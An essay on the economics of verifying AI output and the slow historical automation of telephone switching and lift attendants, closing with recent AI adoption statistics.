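The success rate without AI was 75%. Workers with α below about 0.47 succeed less often than that with AI, but they still prefer to use it. Using AI raises the payoff of a worker who checks nothing from 2.0 to 3.1 and lowers the employer's from 6.75 to 4.9. No one in the model is lazy, overconfident or mistaken about how good the AI is.

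At β = 0.5, checking effort rises smoothly from zero once α passes 0.18, but the share of work delegated, d, changes suddenly. For any given checking effort, the worker's payoff is linear in d, so it is highest at either d = 0 or d = 1. A small change in ability that reverses the slope therefore moves the worker from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

The jump appears among workers with β above 0.72, who find manual work easy enough that unchecked delegation is not worthwhile. A worker with β = 0.8 does everything by hand until α reaches about 0.35, then delegates every task and puts an effort of 0.75 into checking. The success rate falls from 75% to 74%, even though the worker has become slightly better at checking. A better AI can lower the success rate by more. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.1 switches from doing everything by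 hand to delegating everything and checking nothing. The success rate then drops from 75% to 70%.

The change is abrupt because the model is linear in d, the amount of work delegated. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the square of d, some workers delegate only part of their work. Averaging over easy and hard tasks also makes the change more gradual. In both versions, some workers still delegate more than their employer would like.

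In the model, supervision can also end while the supervisor is still employed. With the default stakes and α and β both at 0.5, the worker stops checking once the AI's error rate falls to 12.5%. The employer, who has more at stake, would want some checking until the rate fell to about 1.6%. Between those two rates, the firm pays a supervisor who rationally does no checking. From outside this would resemble automation complacency, but the cause is the worker's incentives rather than a lapse of attention. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same calculation among software reviewers, for whom skimming is rational when the consequences of a missed defect seem remote, even if they mean to be careful.

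Huang and colleagues applied the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. This shows how to estimate the model's parameters from records but does not test its predictions. They left out the 4.9% of cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI reading, because workers in the model never raise false alarms.

### Cheap work and expensive checks

The ability to check is fixed in that model, but in practice people acquire it by doing the work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask what happens across an economy when AI takes over the work from which people learn. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.)

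They give each task two costs. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

c_H = w × t / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time before a result proves right or wrong, and S is the expert's stock of experience. A programmer learns of some coding errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good bet. Catalini and colleagues count that wait as a cost because whoever approved the decision remains answerable for it. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often judge a result before the outcome is known.

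A firm automates a task when automation costs less than the wage, and it can afford to check the result when checking costs less than the firm has budgeted for it. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: machines work and people check | Runaway risk zone: machines work without adequate checks |
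| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: people work and others can check | Pure tacit zone: people work and others cannot readily check |

As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Unless checking also gets cheaper, many of them end up in the runaway risk zone.

Automation may even make checking more expensive. In the simplified version of the model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice, and a fraction δ of it fades each year. It settles at

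S = (routine work + practice) / δ.

Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and none on practice, and δ is 0.1. Experience then settles at 4. If machines take over half the routine work, experience falls towards 2, and the cost of verifying each task rises towards double. Half of that fall takes about seven years, so firms that stop hiring juniors would notice little at first. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They add that experts who correct an AI's mistakes produce training data that makes their own work cheaper to automate.

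Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* reports that employment among younger workers in AI-exposed jobs has fallen by around 16%. This fits the first step of the argument but does not show that anyone's ability to check AI outputs has declined.

The formula also includes the price of a check but not how often the check catches errors, so every affordable check counts as a good one. The argument about juniors assumes that experts' wages stay fixed. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let pay rise faster than experience, so that checks by the most experienced people cost the most. Losing experience would then make checks cheaper, though they would presumably be worse.

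### Why a firm may leave work unchecked

In the model, the harm from unchecked AI work is

X = (1 − τ)(1 − v)N,

where N is the amount of AI work, v is the share that people verify, and τ measures how closely the AI's actions match what people intended. Take 1,000 units of work, of which people verify 600, with τ at 0.9. The harm is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 units. If AI work doubles while people still verify only 600 units, the harm rises to 140. Doubling the work has more than tripled the harm, although the AI is no worse.

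A firm sets its checking budget to minimize the cost of checking plus the part of the harm that it has to pay for. If it pays for none of the harm, its cheapest plan is to check as little as possible. The 30% case in the break-even example works the same way. Each firm's checking also produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that others can use for free, so firms tend to do too little of it. Murray describes how competition can also push companies to release systems before people have fully checked them.

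Unchecked deployment is still right for society as well as for the firm when checking a task costs more than all the damage it would prevent, including damage to outsiders. Some tasks in the runaway risk zone may meet this condition. The zone's boundary depends on what the firm is willing to spend, so one cannot tell from the boundary alone whether the firm is saving money sensibly or passing its losses on to others.

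### Can checking become cheaper?

Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that many checks are already cheap, and they distinguish "easy" from "shaky" verification. For example, people can safely use AI to find mathematical proofs because they can confirm that a proof is correct without knowing how the system found it.

A firm may withdraw its human supervisor sooner if a machine can do the checking. Suppose an automatic test in the $5 example catches 90% of errors before the clerk sees the work. The clerk then stops being worth the cost when the machine's error rate falls to one in 120 actions, because only one action in 1,200 has an error that the test misses.

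Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. If the test really catches only 30% of errors because it misses the same things as the machine, a firm that withdraws the clerk at one error in 120 lets through seven times as many errors as it expects. They model this danger as a penalty, which they assume is large but do not estimate. The danger should be smaller when the checker has independent evidence, for instance from running a program instead of reading it.

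AI can also help people check work, although faster checks are not necessarily more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people reviewing the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With a standard display of the agent's steps, participants missed small but consequential errors. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

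If such a tool halved the cost of a check to $2.50 and left detection at 60%, checking would break even at one error in 2,400. Cheaper checks therefore give firms a reason to keep supervisors longer. The extra confidence is a drawback because a manager might mistake it for a higher detection rate.

In an interview for Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini agreed that adding more technology could create more things to check, but said the tools should condense an AI's behaviour into signals that people can audit, as a cockpit does for a pilot. Firms would also need records of failures and near misses, and rules that make them pay for the risks they create.

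The interviewer also suggested that the argument was really about software. Catalini answered that software comes first because it has the quickest feedback and the most automated tests, but that law, finance and medical triage will follow. If he is right, software may be too optimistic a guide to those fields, where slower feedback makes checking more expensive.

To replace junior work, Catalini proposes simulated practice, in which AI generates difficult cases for people to learn from. In the example above, spending 20% of people's time on it would restore experience to its old level if an hour of simulation taught as much as an hour of real work. Catalini and colleagues point out that a computer can automate any task it can simulate perfectly, so this practice can bring people up to the current frontier of knowledge but not beyond it.

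### Whether liability closes the gap

If the law makes a firm pay for all the damage its machines cause, the break-even rate in the example returns from one in 360 to one in 1,200. Catalini and colleagues expect that firms would then also compete on their ability to guarantee results and pay for failures, which Catalini calls "liability as a service". The market might concentrate in a few firms with enough capital to cover large losses and enough experts to judge the risks. This part of their argument is theoretical.

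Liability has limits. A firm worth $10 million that risks causing $100 million of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it. Harm that emerges years later, or that spreads thinly over many people, may never lead to a claim. Insurance lets a firm pay for more, but if the premium is the same whether or not the firm checks, the firm has less reason to check. Insurers therefore need to see what their clients do, so Catalini and colleagues recommend standard incident reports and auditable records.

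In the model of Huang and colleagues, a worker's checking effort depends on the worker's own stakes, so even a fully liable firm may keep a supervisor who checks nothing. If the firm can observe effort, it can pay for it. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort, a worker with β = 0.5 starts to check at an ability of about 0.14 instead of 0.18. Giving workers a larger share of the benefit from success has mixed results, because the employer gives up part of its own gain.

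In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a presentation at a California state senator's public meeting, Wu (2026) proposed liability for unchecked output, supervised apprenticeships in verification, and public funding for shared benchmarks, audit trails and incident registers. Liability gives firms a reason to pay for checks, but someone still has to train people to do them.

### Predictions that evidence could contradict

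If the break-even rule is right, firms should withdraw supervisors first where errors cost little, checks are expensive and supervisors catch few errors. Higher wages should bring withdrawal forward, and stricter liability should delay it. It would count against the rule if firms withdrew supervisors at the same time whatever an error cost, or kept them long after break-even. At one error in 100,000, the $5 check prevents six cents of losses on average. A firm that still pays for it must have another reason, such as customers' tastes, a legal duty or managers' wish for control. As with the cost of complementary changes, economists would need to measure that reason independently.

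Huang and colleagues' model implies that workers of similar ability may use AI in very different ways, and that weak checkers may do worse with a better system. Rewards for checking should make people check more. If larger rewards didn't reduce the number of errors people missed, limited attention would explain those misses better than incentives would.

Catalini and colleagues' theory implies that unchecked AI work should grow fastest where results take years to emerge and firms pay for little of the harm. Their theory would be weakened if the cost of reliable checks fell as fast as the cost of automation, or if people who had never done junior work checked as well as those who had. Fields with slow feedback are also where the theory is hardest to test, because a few years without visible failures could mean either that the work was sound or that its errors had not yet appeared.

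## Historical records: telephone operators and lift attendants

Machines have almost entirely replaced telephone operators and lift attendants, so the models can be compared with two complete histories. The telephone case mainly shows how slowly a machine spreads, because operators connected calls themselves. Many lift attendants stayed on after the lift could run without them, so their case also shows how supervision works.

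### Ninety years of telephone switching

In the first telephone networks, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting Strowger's calls. As the system developed, callers dialled the number themselves. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved selectors until the circuit was complete. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It converted its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978.

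Feigenbaum and Gross used AT&T's archives to explain the thirty years before the first installation and the almost sixty years after it. At first the machine was not good enough. In trials in the early 1900s it neither saved much money nor improved service, partly because operators had become fast and accurate. AT&T's engineers tested automatic equipment almost continuously from 1907, but the equipment took about another decade to match operators' speed and accuracy. In 1917 the company began advising its regional subsidiaries to install the machines in large cities with several exchanges. Its engineers expected the machines to reduce the number of operators needed by 70–80%.

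By then manual service in large cities was under strain. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. Most calls needed two operators, one to take the request and another to ring the person called. AT&T also feared that it would run out of operators. The industry employed nearly 190,000 by 1930, most of them young women, and according to an internal memo that year, AT&T would soon need most of the young women in American cities. Its narrow hiring criteria made the shortage worse.

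### One task connected to all the others

Smaller telephone companies, known as independents, were using automatic exchanges commercially at least fifteen years before AT&T adopted them. In 1904 AT&T's engineers inspected Strowger exchanges that independents were running in Chicago, Dayton and several other cities.

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the difference to how AT&T had built its business around operators. The operator who took a call also timed it, wrote the billing ticket and helped callers who did not know the number. Telephone numbers were also designed to be spoken to an operator. In large cities, callers gave the name of an exchange and a four-digit number, but a dial could send only digits. AT&T solved this by matching letters to the digits on the dial, so that callers could enter a three-character prefix for the exchange. It then had to issue new handsets and directories,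 and use newspapers, radio, cinemas and demonstrations to teach people to dial. Some customers resented doing the operator's work. AT&T also needed equipment to link dial exchanges with manual ones, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.

Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an "integral task", one that interacts with all the others. In their model, the cost of each activity in the business is

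g = 1 − (α/2)(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β × m.

Here γ₀ is 1 if the firm has automated the integral task and 0 if it has not, and γᵢ is defined the same way for the activity's own task. The saving from automating both is α. The term m is 1 if the two tasks use the same method, whether manual or automatic, and β is the benefit of that match.

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. With both tasks manual, the cost is 0.85. Automating only the switching raises it to 0.90, because the firm saves 0.10 but loses the 0.15 benefit of matching the two tasks. Automating both lowers it to 0.65. Whenever β is greater than α/2, as it is here, automating switching alone loses money even if the machine is free. Automating everything avoids this loss, but the firm must then pay for equipment or reorganisation in every activity, and only a large firm may be able to recover that expense. If a better machine raised α to 0.4, automating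 switching alone would cut the cost to 0.80, and the firm could start there.

The model matches the order of events at AT&T, which improved the machine and adapted the business before adopting the machine widely. But Feigenbaum and Gross do not measure β, so we cannot tell from the model how many of the thirty years were due to these connections and how many to poor equipment.

### How dial service changed the workforce

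To find out what happened when a city changed to dial telephones, Feigenbaum and Gross reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages and an AT&T list of large cities. They found 688 cities that had begun the change by April 1940 and matched as many as they could to census records from 1910 to 1940. They mainly compared 261 small and medium-sized cities that changed with about 2,600 that did not.

Automation reduced the number of operators by an estimated 36% (−0.443 on a logarithmic scale), though Feigenbaum and Gross describe the fall as nearly 50%. Telephone companies still needed people for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. The remaining operators were on average a year and a half older, which is consistent with machines having taken over the simpler work.

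The companies also employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, and fewer electricians. The number of managers rose slightly while the total workforce shrank by about a quarter, so each manager had fewer people to supervise. These figures support the view that automating one task changed the work around it. They are weaker evidence that the need for such changes delayed automation, because they come from cities that had already converted.

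### Large cities first

After 1920, dial service spread from large cities to progressively smaller ones. The table shows the average 1910 adult population of the cities that switched to dial in each period.

| First dial exchange | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|
| 1921–1925 | 117,000 |
| 1926–1930 | 44,000 |
| 1931–1935 | 18,000 |
| 1936–1940 | 9,000 |
| After 1940 | 4,000 |

By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500. The threshold model predicts this pattern. Local labour shortages do not explain it, because cities where more young women had jobs were no more likely to automate early.

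Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the advantage of large cities was greater than in the ordinary threshold model. They assume that the cost of manual service depends on the number of possible connections, which grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, Q. If a machine saves s per possible connection and costs F, it pays when sQ²/2 > F, or

Q > √(2F/s).

The machine's cost has to fall by three-quarters to halve the threshold, compared with half in the ordinary model. Small towns would therefore wait a long time even if the equipment improved steadily. Santa Catalina Island, which had only about 2,000 people, did not get an automatic exchange until 1978. There were also many small towns. In 1940, 43.5% of Americans still lived in rural areas.

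The squared term probably exaggerates the problem, since people call only a few of the subscribers they could call. The number of employees per million calls in the industry fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T had installed any dial telephones. These figures are not evidence that manual service was becoming unworkable everywhere, although a national average could hide rising costs in the largest cities.

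Some very small exchanges also had a reason to automate early. Independent telephone companies bought Strowger equipment especially for rural exchanges, where it was hard to provide an operator day and night.

### Did the monopoly cause the delay?

A 1913 settlement with the Justice Department effectively made AT&T a regulated monopoly. Regulators limited its return on capital, and a firm that can't keep what it saves has less reason to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that this kind of regulation instead encouraged AT&T to spend on equipment rather than wages, because it could use the investment to justify higher prices. Newspapers did report price rises when cities changed to dial.

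Other countries took as long to automate their telephone exchanges. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. In Australia the dates were 1912 and 1991. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows how competition would have affected the pace.

The independents are a better guide, since many competed with AT&T and they automated first. But they were also smaller and had less of a manual network to adapt. Competition can also slow adoption. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a study of cement plants that found plants with more competitors were less likely to buy fuel-efficient kilns, because each sold too little to recover the cost. Monopoly may explain part of AT&T's late start, but it is less likely to explain why cities automated in order of size, since the machine saved more in large cities under any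 form of ownership.

### What lift attendants still did

The architectural historian Lee Gray has traced the disappearance of lift attendants in a series of articles. Otis sold a push-button lift for private houses from 1898, and promised in its January 1902 brochure that "a child can operate the car with entire safety", according to Elevator World. The illustrations showed girls pressing the buttons, and one included a stop button. The Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, examined the lift that year and noted in its report that lifts for public buildings were easier to design in one respect, because an attendant could use discretion.

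In a busy building, lift attendants constantly judged when the car was full, passed floors where it could take nobody else, controlled the doors and brought the car level with the landing. Engineers automated these tasks at different times. Automatic levelling, which let fast lifts stop accurately, arrived in the early 1920s.

Somebody also had to coordinate the cars, or several might answer the same call. Large buildings employed a "starter" to manage the attendants and the flow of passengers, according to Elevator World's *Elevator Car Equipment in the Early 20th Century*. A history on Scalar describes a dispatcher on the main-floor balcony of New York's Woolworth Building, who had a board of lamps showing where each car was. A 1927 newspaper report in Papers Past describes a clock that timed the cars in a Broadway office building to leave the ground floor every thirty seconds.

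### Running several lifts without attendants

The Otis engineers David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson designed a system to automate much of this coordination. They applied for patents on a version with an attendant in February 1925 and on one without an attendant in May. In the second version, as Elevator World explains, a car stopped for everyone waiting to travel in its direction, and only one car answered each call. One car answered most calls when demand was light, and others started as demand grew. When the cars had answered every call, they returned to chosen floors. A sensor under the car's floor detected whether anyone was inside.

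A serious limitation of this system, known as collective control, was that passengers had to open and close the doors by hand. Elevator World reports that owners did not typically use the version without attendants in busy buildings. Power-operated doors existed by the mid-1920s, but Gray suggests that they may have been too crude to be safe without an attendant. Some buildings instead used "dual control", with an attendant at rush hours and push buttons the rest of the day.

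An undated Otis advertisement recommended full-time attendants for busy buildings, to prevent overcrowding and get people on and off promptly. According to a 1931 article in Popular Science, Otis developed its "signal-control" lifts for slow service without attendants in apartment houses, then adapted the idea for fast lifts with attendants in tall buildings.

In 1950 Otis announced a door that sensed passengers and reversed before touching them, as Otis (1960) recalled in a Hong Kong advertisement. The same year, an eleven-storey building in Dallas became the first with Otis high-speed lifts that needed no attendant, according to Otis' *Our history*. Time's *Goods & Services* describes a similar system in an insurance building in Evanston, Illinois. It made more trips up in the morning and more down at closing time, and cost only 2½% more to install than lifts with attendants. Otis said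 the system made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time.

Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, applied for a patent in 1950 on the assumption that lifts without attendants were impractical in busy offices. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* recounts that he proposed moving the attendants to a desk on the ground floor, where they would watch the cars on television, ask passengers for their floors over a loudspeaker and dispatch the cars. Charles Lerch, a former Otis employee, worked on replacing the attendant's judgement. He designed a sign that flashed "OUT" when passengers were about to leave a car, and a floor of sprung panels that detected when the car was full.

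### Recorded voices, telephones and stop buttons

In the summer of 1954, Westinghouse introduced its "Phantom Voice" in one of the ten automatic lifts at the new National Distillers Building in New York. Otis followed with "Elevoice" in June 1955. Most of the recordings that Elevator World lists told passengers what to do, such as press a floor button or release the doors. A few were meant to calm people. One began "Be calm", and another told passengers who had pressed the emergency button how to restart the car or speak to an engineer.

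The trade magazine *Engineering News-Record* described the Otis system as a way to reduce confusion during the change from attendants to automatic lifts. *The New Yorker* called the public "leery" of these lifts and described the voice as temporary. Both may have been right, since a passenger can fear a machine and also not know how to use it. None of these reports compares passengers' behaviour with and without the voice, so they do not show whether it made passengers less afraid.

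The stop button was much older than the voices. Cyprien Mailloux included one in his 1895 design, and Henn credits the button with calming passengers during a campaign half a century later. The telephone also had a practical purpose, because a passenger alone in a stuck lift needed a way to get help. *Section 27-994* of the New York City Administrative Code requires an emergency signal or telephone in any lift that ever runs without a designated operator.

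The best evidence that fear kept attendants employed is a 1954 article in *The New Yorker* about owners waiting for their tenants to become braver. Under the break-even rule, those owners were paying for their tenants' comfort rather than for attendants to catch errors. But the article is humorous, its writer preferred a talking lift to a talking attendant, and it includes neither a count of the buildings nor the length of the owners' wait.

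A study in Houston suggests that regular users adapted within a few years. John Persohn, an Otis engineer and graduate student, timed passengers on fifteen mornings in 1956 and 1957 in an office building that had opened in 1952. Elevator World's *Elevator Passenger Transfer Time Study (1957)* reports that the passengers moved quickly and understood the automatic doors. The time they took to get off, per passenger and per stop, was about a third of the figure engineers used for lifts with attendants. They usually waited for another car once one was about 62% full, so overcrowding was not a problem. The passengers were employees who used the same lifts every day, and Persohn did not observe the building's first months, when any fear would have been greatest.

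### Did fear delay automatic lifts by fifty years?

The technical record does not support public dislike as an explanation for the whole fifty-year delay in adopting automatic lifts. In the popular story, told by Henn, people hated these lifts until a strike in 1945 persuaded the industry to reassure them with measures such as stop buttons and advertisements showing children. But Otis was already using both in 1902, when the lift it was selling could not serve a busy office building.

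| Period | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| 1900–1925 | No good system for running a bank of busy lifts without attendants |
| 1925–1950 | Hand-operated doors and limited control of rush-hour traffic |
| After 1950, in new buildings | Some tenants' unease |
| After 1950, in old buildings | The cost of replacing lifts that still worked |

Technical limits can therefore account for most of the delay up to 1950 in busy buildings. Passengers' fear might have contributed indirectly, if manufacturers put less effort into safe automatic doors because they expected passengers to refuse the lifts. Otis's 1925 control panel for attendants had many switches, which Gray sees as a sign of some reluctance to dispense with attendants. Yet Otis was advertising lifts without attendants in the 1920s, and by then it had been selling them to householders for over twenty years. After 1950, fear probably delayed the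 switch to lifts without attendants by a few years in some new buildings.

Wages made a larger difference to how fast owners replaced old lifts. In 1927 an Otis representative estimated that four attendants, enough to run two apartment-house lifts around the clock, cost about $4,000 a year, or $1,000 each. In 1963 the Empire State Building planned to install 58 automatic lifts for $2 million and dismiss 65 of its 100 attendants, according to Real Time 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). Management expected to recover the cost within five years, which implies a saving of at least $6,150 a year for each attendant. That is more than six times the 1927 figure, while consumer prices had risen by only about three-quarters.

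Shorter working hours would also have raised the cost of staffing lifts. Keeping two lifts staffed at all times takes 336 hours a week, or 84 hours for each of four attendants. With a 40-hour week, the same coverage takes more than eight attendants.

The same figures help to explain why new buildings automated first. The Empire State Building's new lifts cost about $34,500 each. If a lift in a new building cost roughly the same, a 2½% premium for automatic control would be under $900, less than the owner would save in two months by employing one fewer attendant. The owner of an old building had to pay for the whole conversion. By the union president's estimate, New York still had 10,000 attendants in 1963, down from 35,000 in 1950, a fall of about 9% a year.

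### Strikes, building codes and contracts

Strikes gave owners another reason to want automatic lifts. New York's attendants had already walked out in April 1920, 25 years before the 1945 strike, when their union claimed over 17,000 members. Thousands of people had to climb the stairs. Utah Digital Newspapers' *Elevator Men Quit, N. Y. Climbs Stairs* reports that building owners looked for women who had run the lifts during the First World War to replace the strikers. Owners could not yet buy a machine that would do the attendants' job in a skyscraper.

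The New York lift strike of September 1945 kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs, by Henn's account. Otis installed its first high-speed lifts without attendants five years later, in Dallas. In 1953 manufacturers said that Chicago led the country in fully automatic office lifts, according to Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators* (1953). If the strike had been the main cause of automation, New York should have led. The strike may still have encouraged manufacturers, because New York had a quarter of all American lifts in 1936, as Papers Past's *Vertical Traffic* reports. Comparing orders for automatic lifts in New York and other cities before and after 1945 would better test the strike's effect.

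Building codes seem to have mattered less. The first American safety code for lifts, issued in 1921, already had a provision for "button-control" lifts, according to Elevator World's *The American Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators, Part 3*. A municipal code from New York State, published by eCode360, requires a competent operator aged 18 or over in every passenger lift except fully automatic ones. Such rules let owners withdraw attendants from automatic lifts but not from lifts that needed a driver. Other cities may have had stricter rules.

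There is less evidence about union contracts. In 1953 the president of the Chicago attendants' union, which represented 4,000 people, appealed directly to tenants, warning them about robberies and assaults and saying that automatic lifts would not lower their rent. The union would have had less need to campaign if its contracts had guaranteed the jobs. The Empire State Building's plan to dismiss 65 attendants also suggests that no contract there prevented it, although contracts elsewhere may have differed. The main New York union, Local 32B, outlasted the job. Striking attendants had founded it in 1934, and it had 42,801 members in 1976, according to Reuther Library's *Local 32B Headquarters, 1954* (2008).

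The Chicago union's warning about crime reflected a real worry. Passengers could trust the machinery completely and still want someone to watch the other passengers. Real Time 1960s reports that by 1963 some young women in New York would not enter an empty automatic lift because they were afraid of who might get in. No police figures showed that crime had risen. Some new buildings installed cameras in the lifts for the doorman to watch, which gave him part of the attendant's role. A building code published by the International Code Council requires mirrors in self-service lifts in apartment buildings so that people can see who is inside before they enter.

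### What two successes cannot show

Telephone exchanges and lifts were automated in opposite orders. AT&T automated its largest cities first because they offered the largest savings. Lifts lost their attendants first in private houses and small apartment buildings, because early automatic lifts could handle only light traffic. Large users may therefore be first or last to automate, depending on whether the machine can yet do their work.

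Both cases are also unusual because the machines eventually took over almost completely, whereas Bessen found that automation very rarely eliminates an occupation. Two such cases cannot show how often a supervised machine ends up running alone, or how long that usually takes. A fair sample would include machines that failed and jobs in which people still supervise the machine. Even lift attendants have not vanished entirely. In 2023 New York's transport authority faced protests over a plan to reassign two dozen of them from five deep subway stations, according to Elevator World's *The Same as It Was*.

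The delays look more predictable in hindsight than they did at the time. In 1940 a witness told Congress that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years", but it took another 38 years. In the early 1950s, lift attendants in Philadelphia told a reporter that automatic lifts would not replace them for many years.

Henn's use of the lift as a lesson for driverless cars has limits. A lift moves in a closed shaft and can usually protect its passengers by stopping, whereas a car that stops in traffic may endanger its passengers and other people. Office workers could also learn within a few weeks that a lift came when they called it and stopped where they asked. Users have much less evidence to learn from when a machine's errors are rare or take years to appear, so the Houston passengers' quick adjustment is a poor guide to how long people will want such a machine supervised.

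Feigenbaum and Gross apply the AT&T case more widely, including to AI. They expect a task to be difficult to automate when it has become a bottleneck connected to many other tasks. One of their examples is the US tax authority, which in the 1960s needed new taxpayer numbers and had to move work between offices before computers could process returns. They chose these examples knowing how each had turned out. A stronger test would rate tasks by how many others they affect before anyone automates them, and then measure how long each takes to automate.

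## Adoption statistics: past technologies and AI

International statistics cover many more technologies than telephone exchanges and lifts, but they too leave out inventions that hardly anyone adopted. They also separate when a technology reaches a country from how much people there later use it.

### How long a technology takes to arrive

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. The study covered 15 technologies, from steamships and telegraphs to mobile phones and MRI scanners, in 166 countries over two centuries.

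Few countries recorded when a technology first arrived, but many counted how much of it was in use, such as tonnes of merchant shipping. Comin and Hobijn inferred the arrival date from how that amount grew. Their model assumes that users gain a lot from the first few versions of a technology and less from each later one, so growth is fast just after arrival and then slackens. With their assumed values for two constants filled in, the equation is

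m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[0.3 ln(t − T) − 0.7(y − l)],

where m is the logarithm of the amount in use in year t, y is the logarithm of national income, y − l is the logarithm of income per person, and T is the year of arrival. β₁ differs from country to country. β₂ and β₃ describe the technology, so Comin and Hobijn estimated them from American data and applied them everywhere. After allowing for income, only T can then bend a country's curve.

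In a 2008 draft of the paper, for example, Comin and Hobijn estimated that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. With T as the arrival year, the term ln(t − T) rises by 1/(t − T) a year, which in 1910 was 1/97 for the United States, 1/42 for Argentina and 1/9 for Japan. Japan's curve was the steepest of the three, so the model gives it the latest arrival date. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the estimated American lag is 25 years.

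The method often fails. In the draft, Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 combinations of country and technology, but in 394 of them the estimated arrival date was more than ten years before the technology was invented. They based their results on the 836 estimates that were plausible and precise. Even these varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years around the draft's average of 47.

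The 45-year average measures how long a technology takes to reach a country, not how long most people there take to get it. It also includes very late arrivals, such as ships in Nigeria. For both reasons, it is a poor forecast for firms in rich countries.

Newer technologies have arrived sooner after their invention. Comin and Hobijn found that this acceleration ran through the whole two centuries and began long before computers. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, reports that lags fell from 50 years in the period before 1950 to 15 years in the period after 2000. Part of that fall may be an illusion, because a technology invented in 2005 cannot yet have a lag of much more than twenty years, and an average may leave out the countries that still don't have it.

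### How much people use it

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average adoption lag of 42 years. They also estimated each country's intensity of use, which is how much of a technology it uses relative to its income, after adjusting for a late start. A late arrival shifts a country's adoption curve to the right, while low intensity moves the curve down and keeps it there.

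The gap in arrival dates between rich and poor countries is smaller for recent technologies than for old ones, but the gap in intensity is larger. On average, intensity outside the West was 47% of the Western level. Comin and Mestieri calculate that arrival dates and intensity together account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000, and that intensity accounts for the part that occurred in the twentieth century.

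This seems to conflict with an earlier paper, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, in which Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year. Both results can be true if late starters partly catch up on each technology but remain further behind on newer ones.

Comin and colleagues also found that technologies do not follow the logistic curve when the measure includes how much each adopter uses them. The share of adopters cannot exceed 100%, but each adopter's use can keep growing. Total use is the number of potential users, times the share who have adopted, times the use per adopter. If half the staff of a 1,000-person firm use AI for an hour a week, the firm's total is 500 hours. If a tenth of the staff at another firm of that size use it for twenty hours a week, the total is 2,000 hours, which is four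 times the use with a fifth as many users.

### Current figures for AI

Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports the latest figures from the US Census Bureau, which surveys firms every two weeks. Gallup polled employees for *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), and McKinsey surveyed companies for *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026). *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) measures the use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. TechInformed gives a later figure from economists at the St. Louis Fed, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* tracks several surveys.

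| Who | What counts | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms (Census Bureau) | Any use of AI in the business | Reported December 2026 | About 25% |
| US employees (Gallup) | Use at work at least a few times a year | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
| US employees (Gallup) | Daily use at work | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% |
| US workers (TechInformed) | Use on the job | January 2026 | 43% |
| Adults (Stanford Digital Economy Lab) | Generative AI, at work or at home | May 2026 | 62% |
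| US adults aged 18–64 (Bick and colleagues) | Generative AI, at work or at home | August 2025 | 54.6% |
| Companies (McKinsey) | Any effect of AI on operating profit | 2026 | 37% |

Gallup counts more than three times as many users under its wider definition as it does when it counts only daily users. The Stanford figures show a similar gap. Nearly 90% of users use generative AI every week but only a quarter use it every day, so daily users are about 16% of everyone surveyed. People do seem to be using AI more often. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use had more than doubled.

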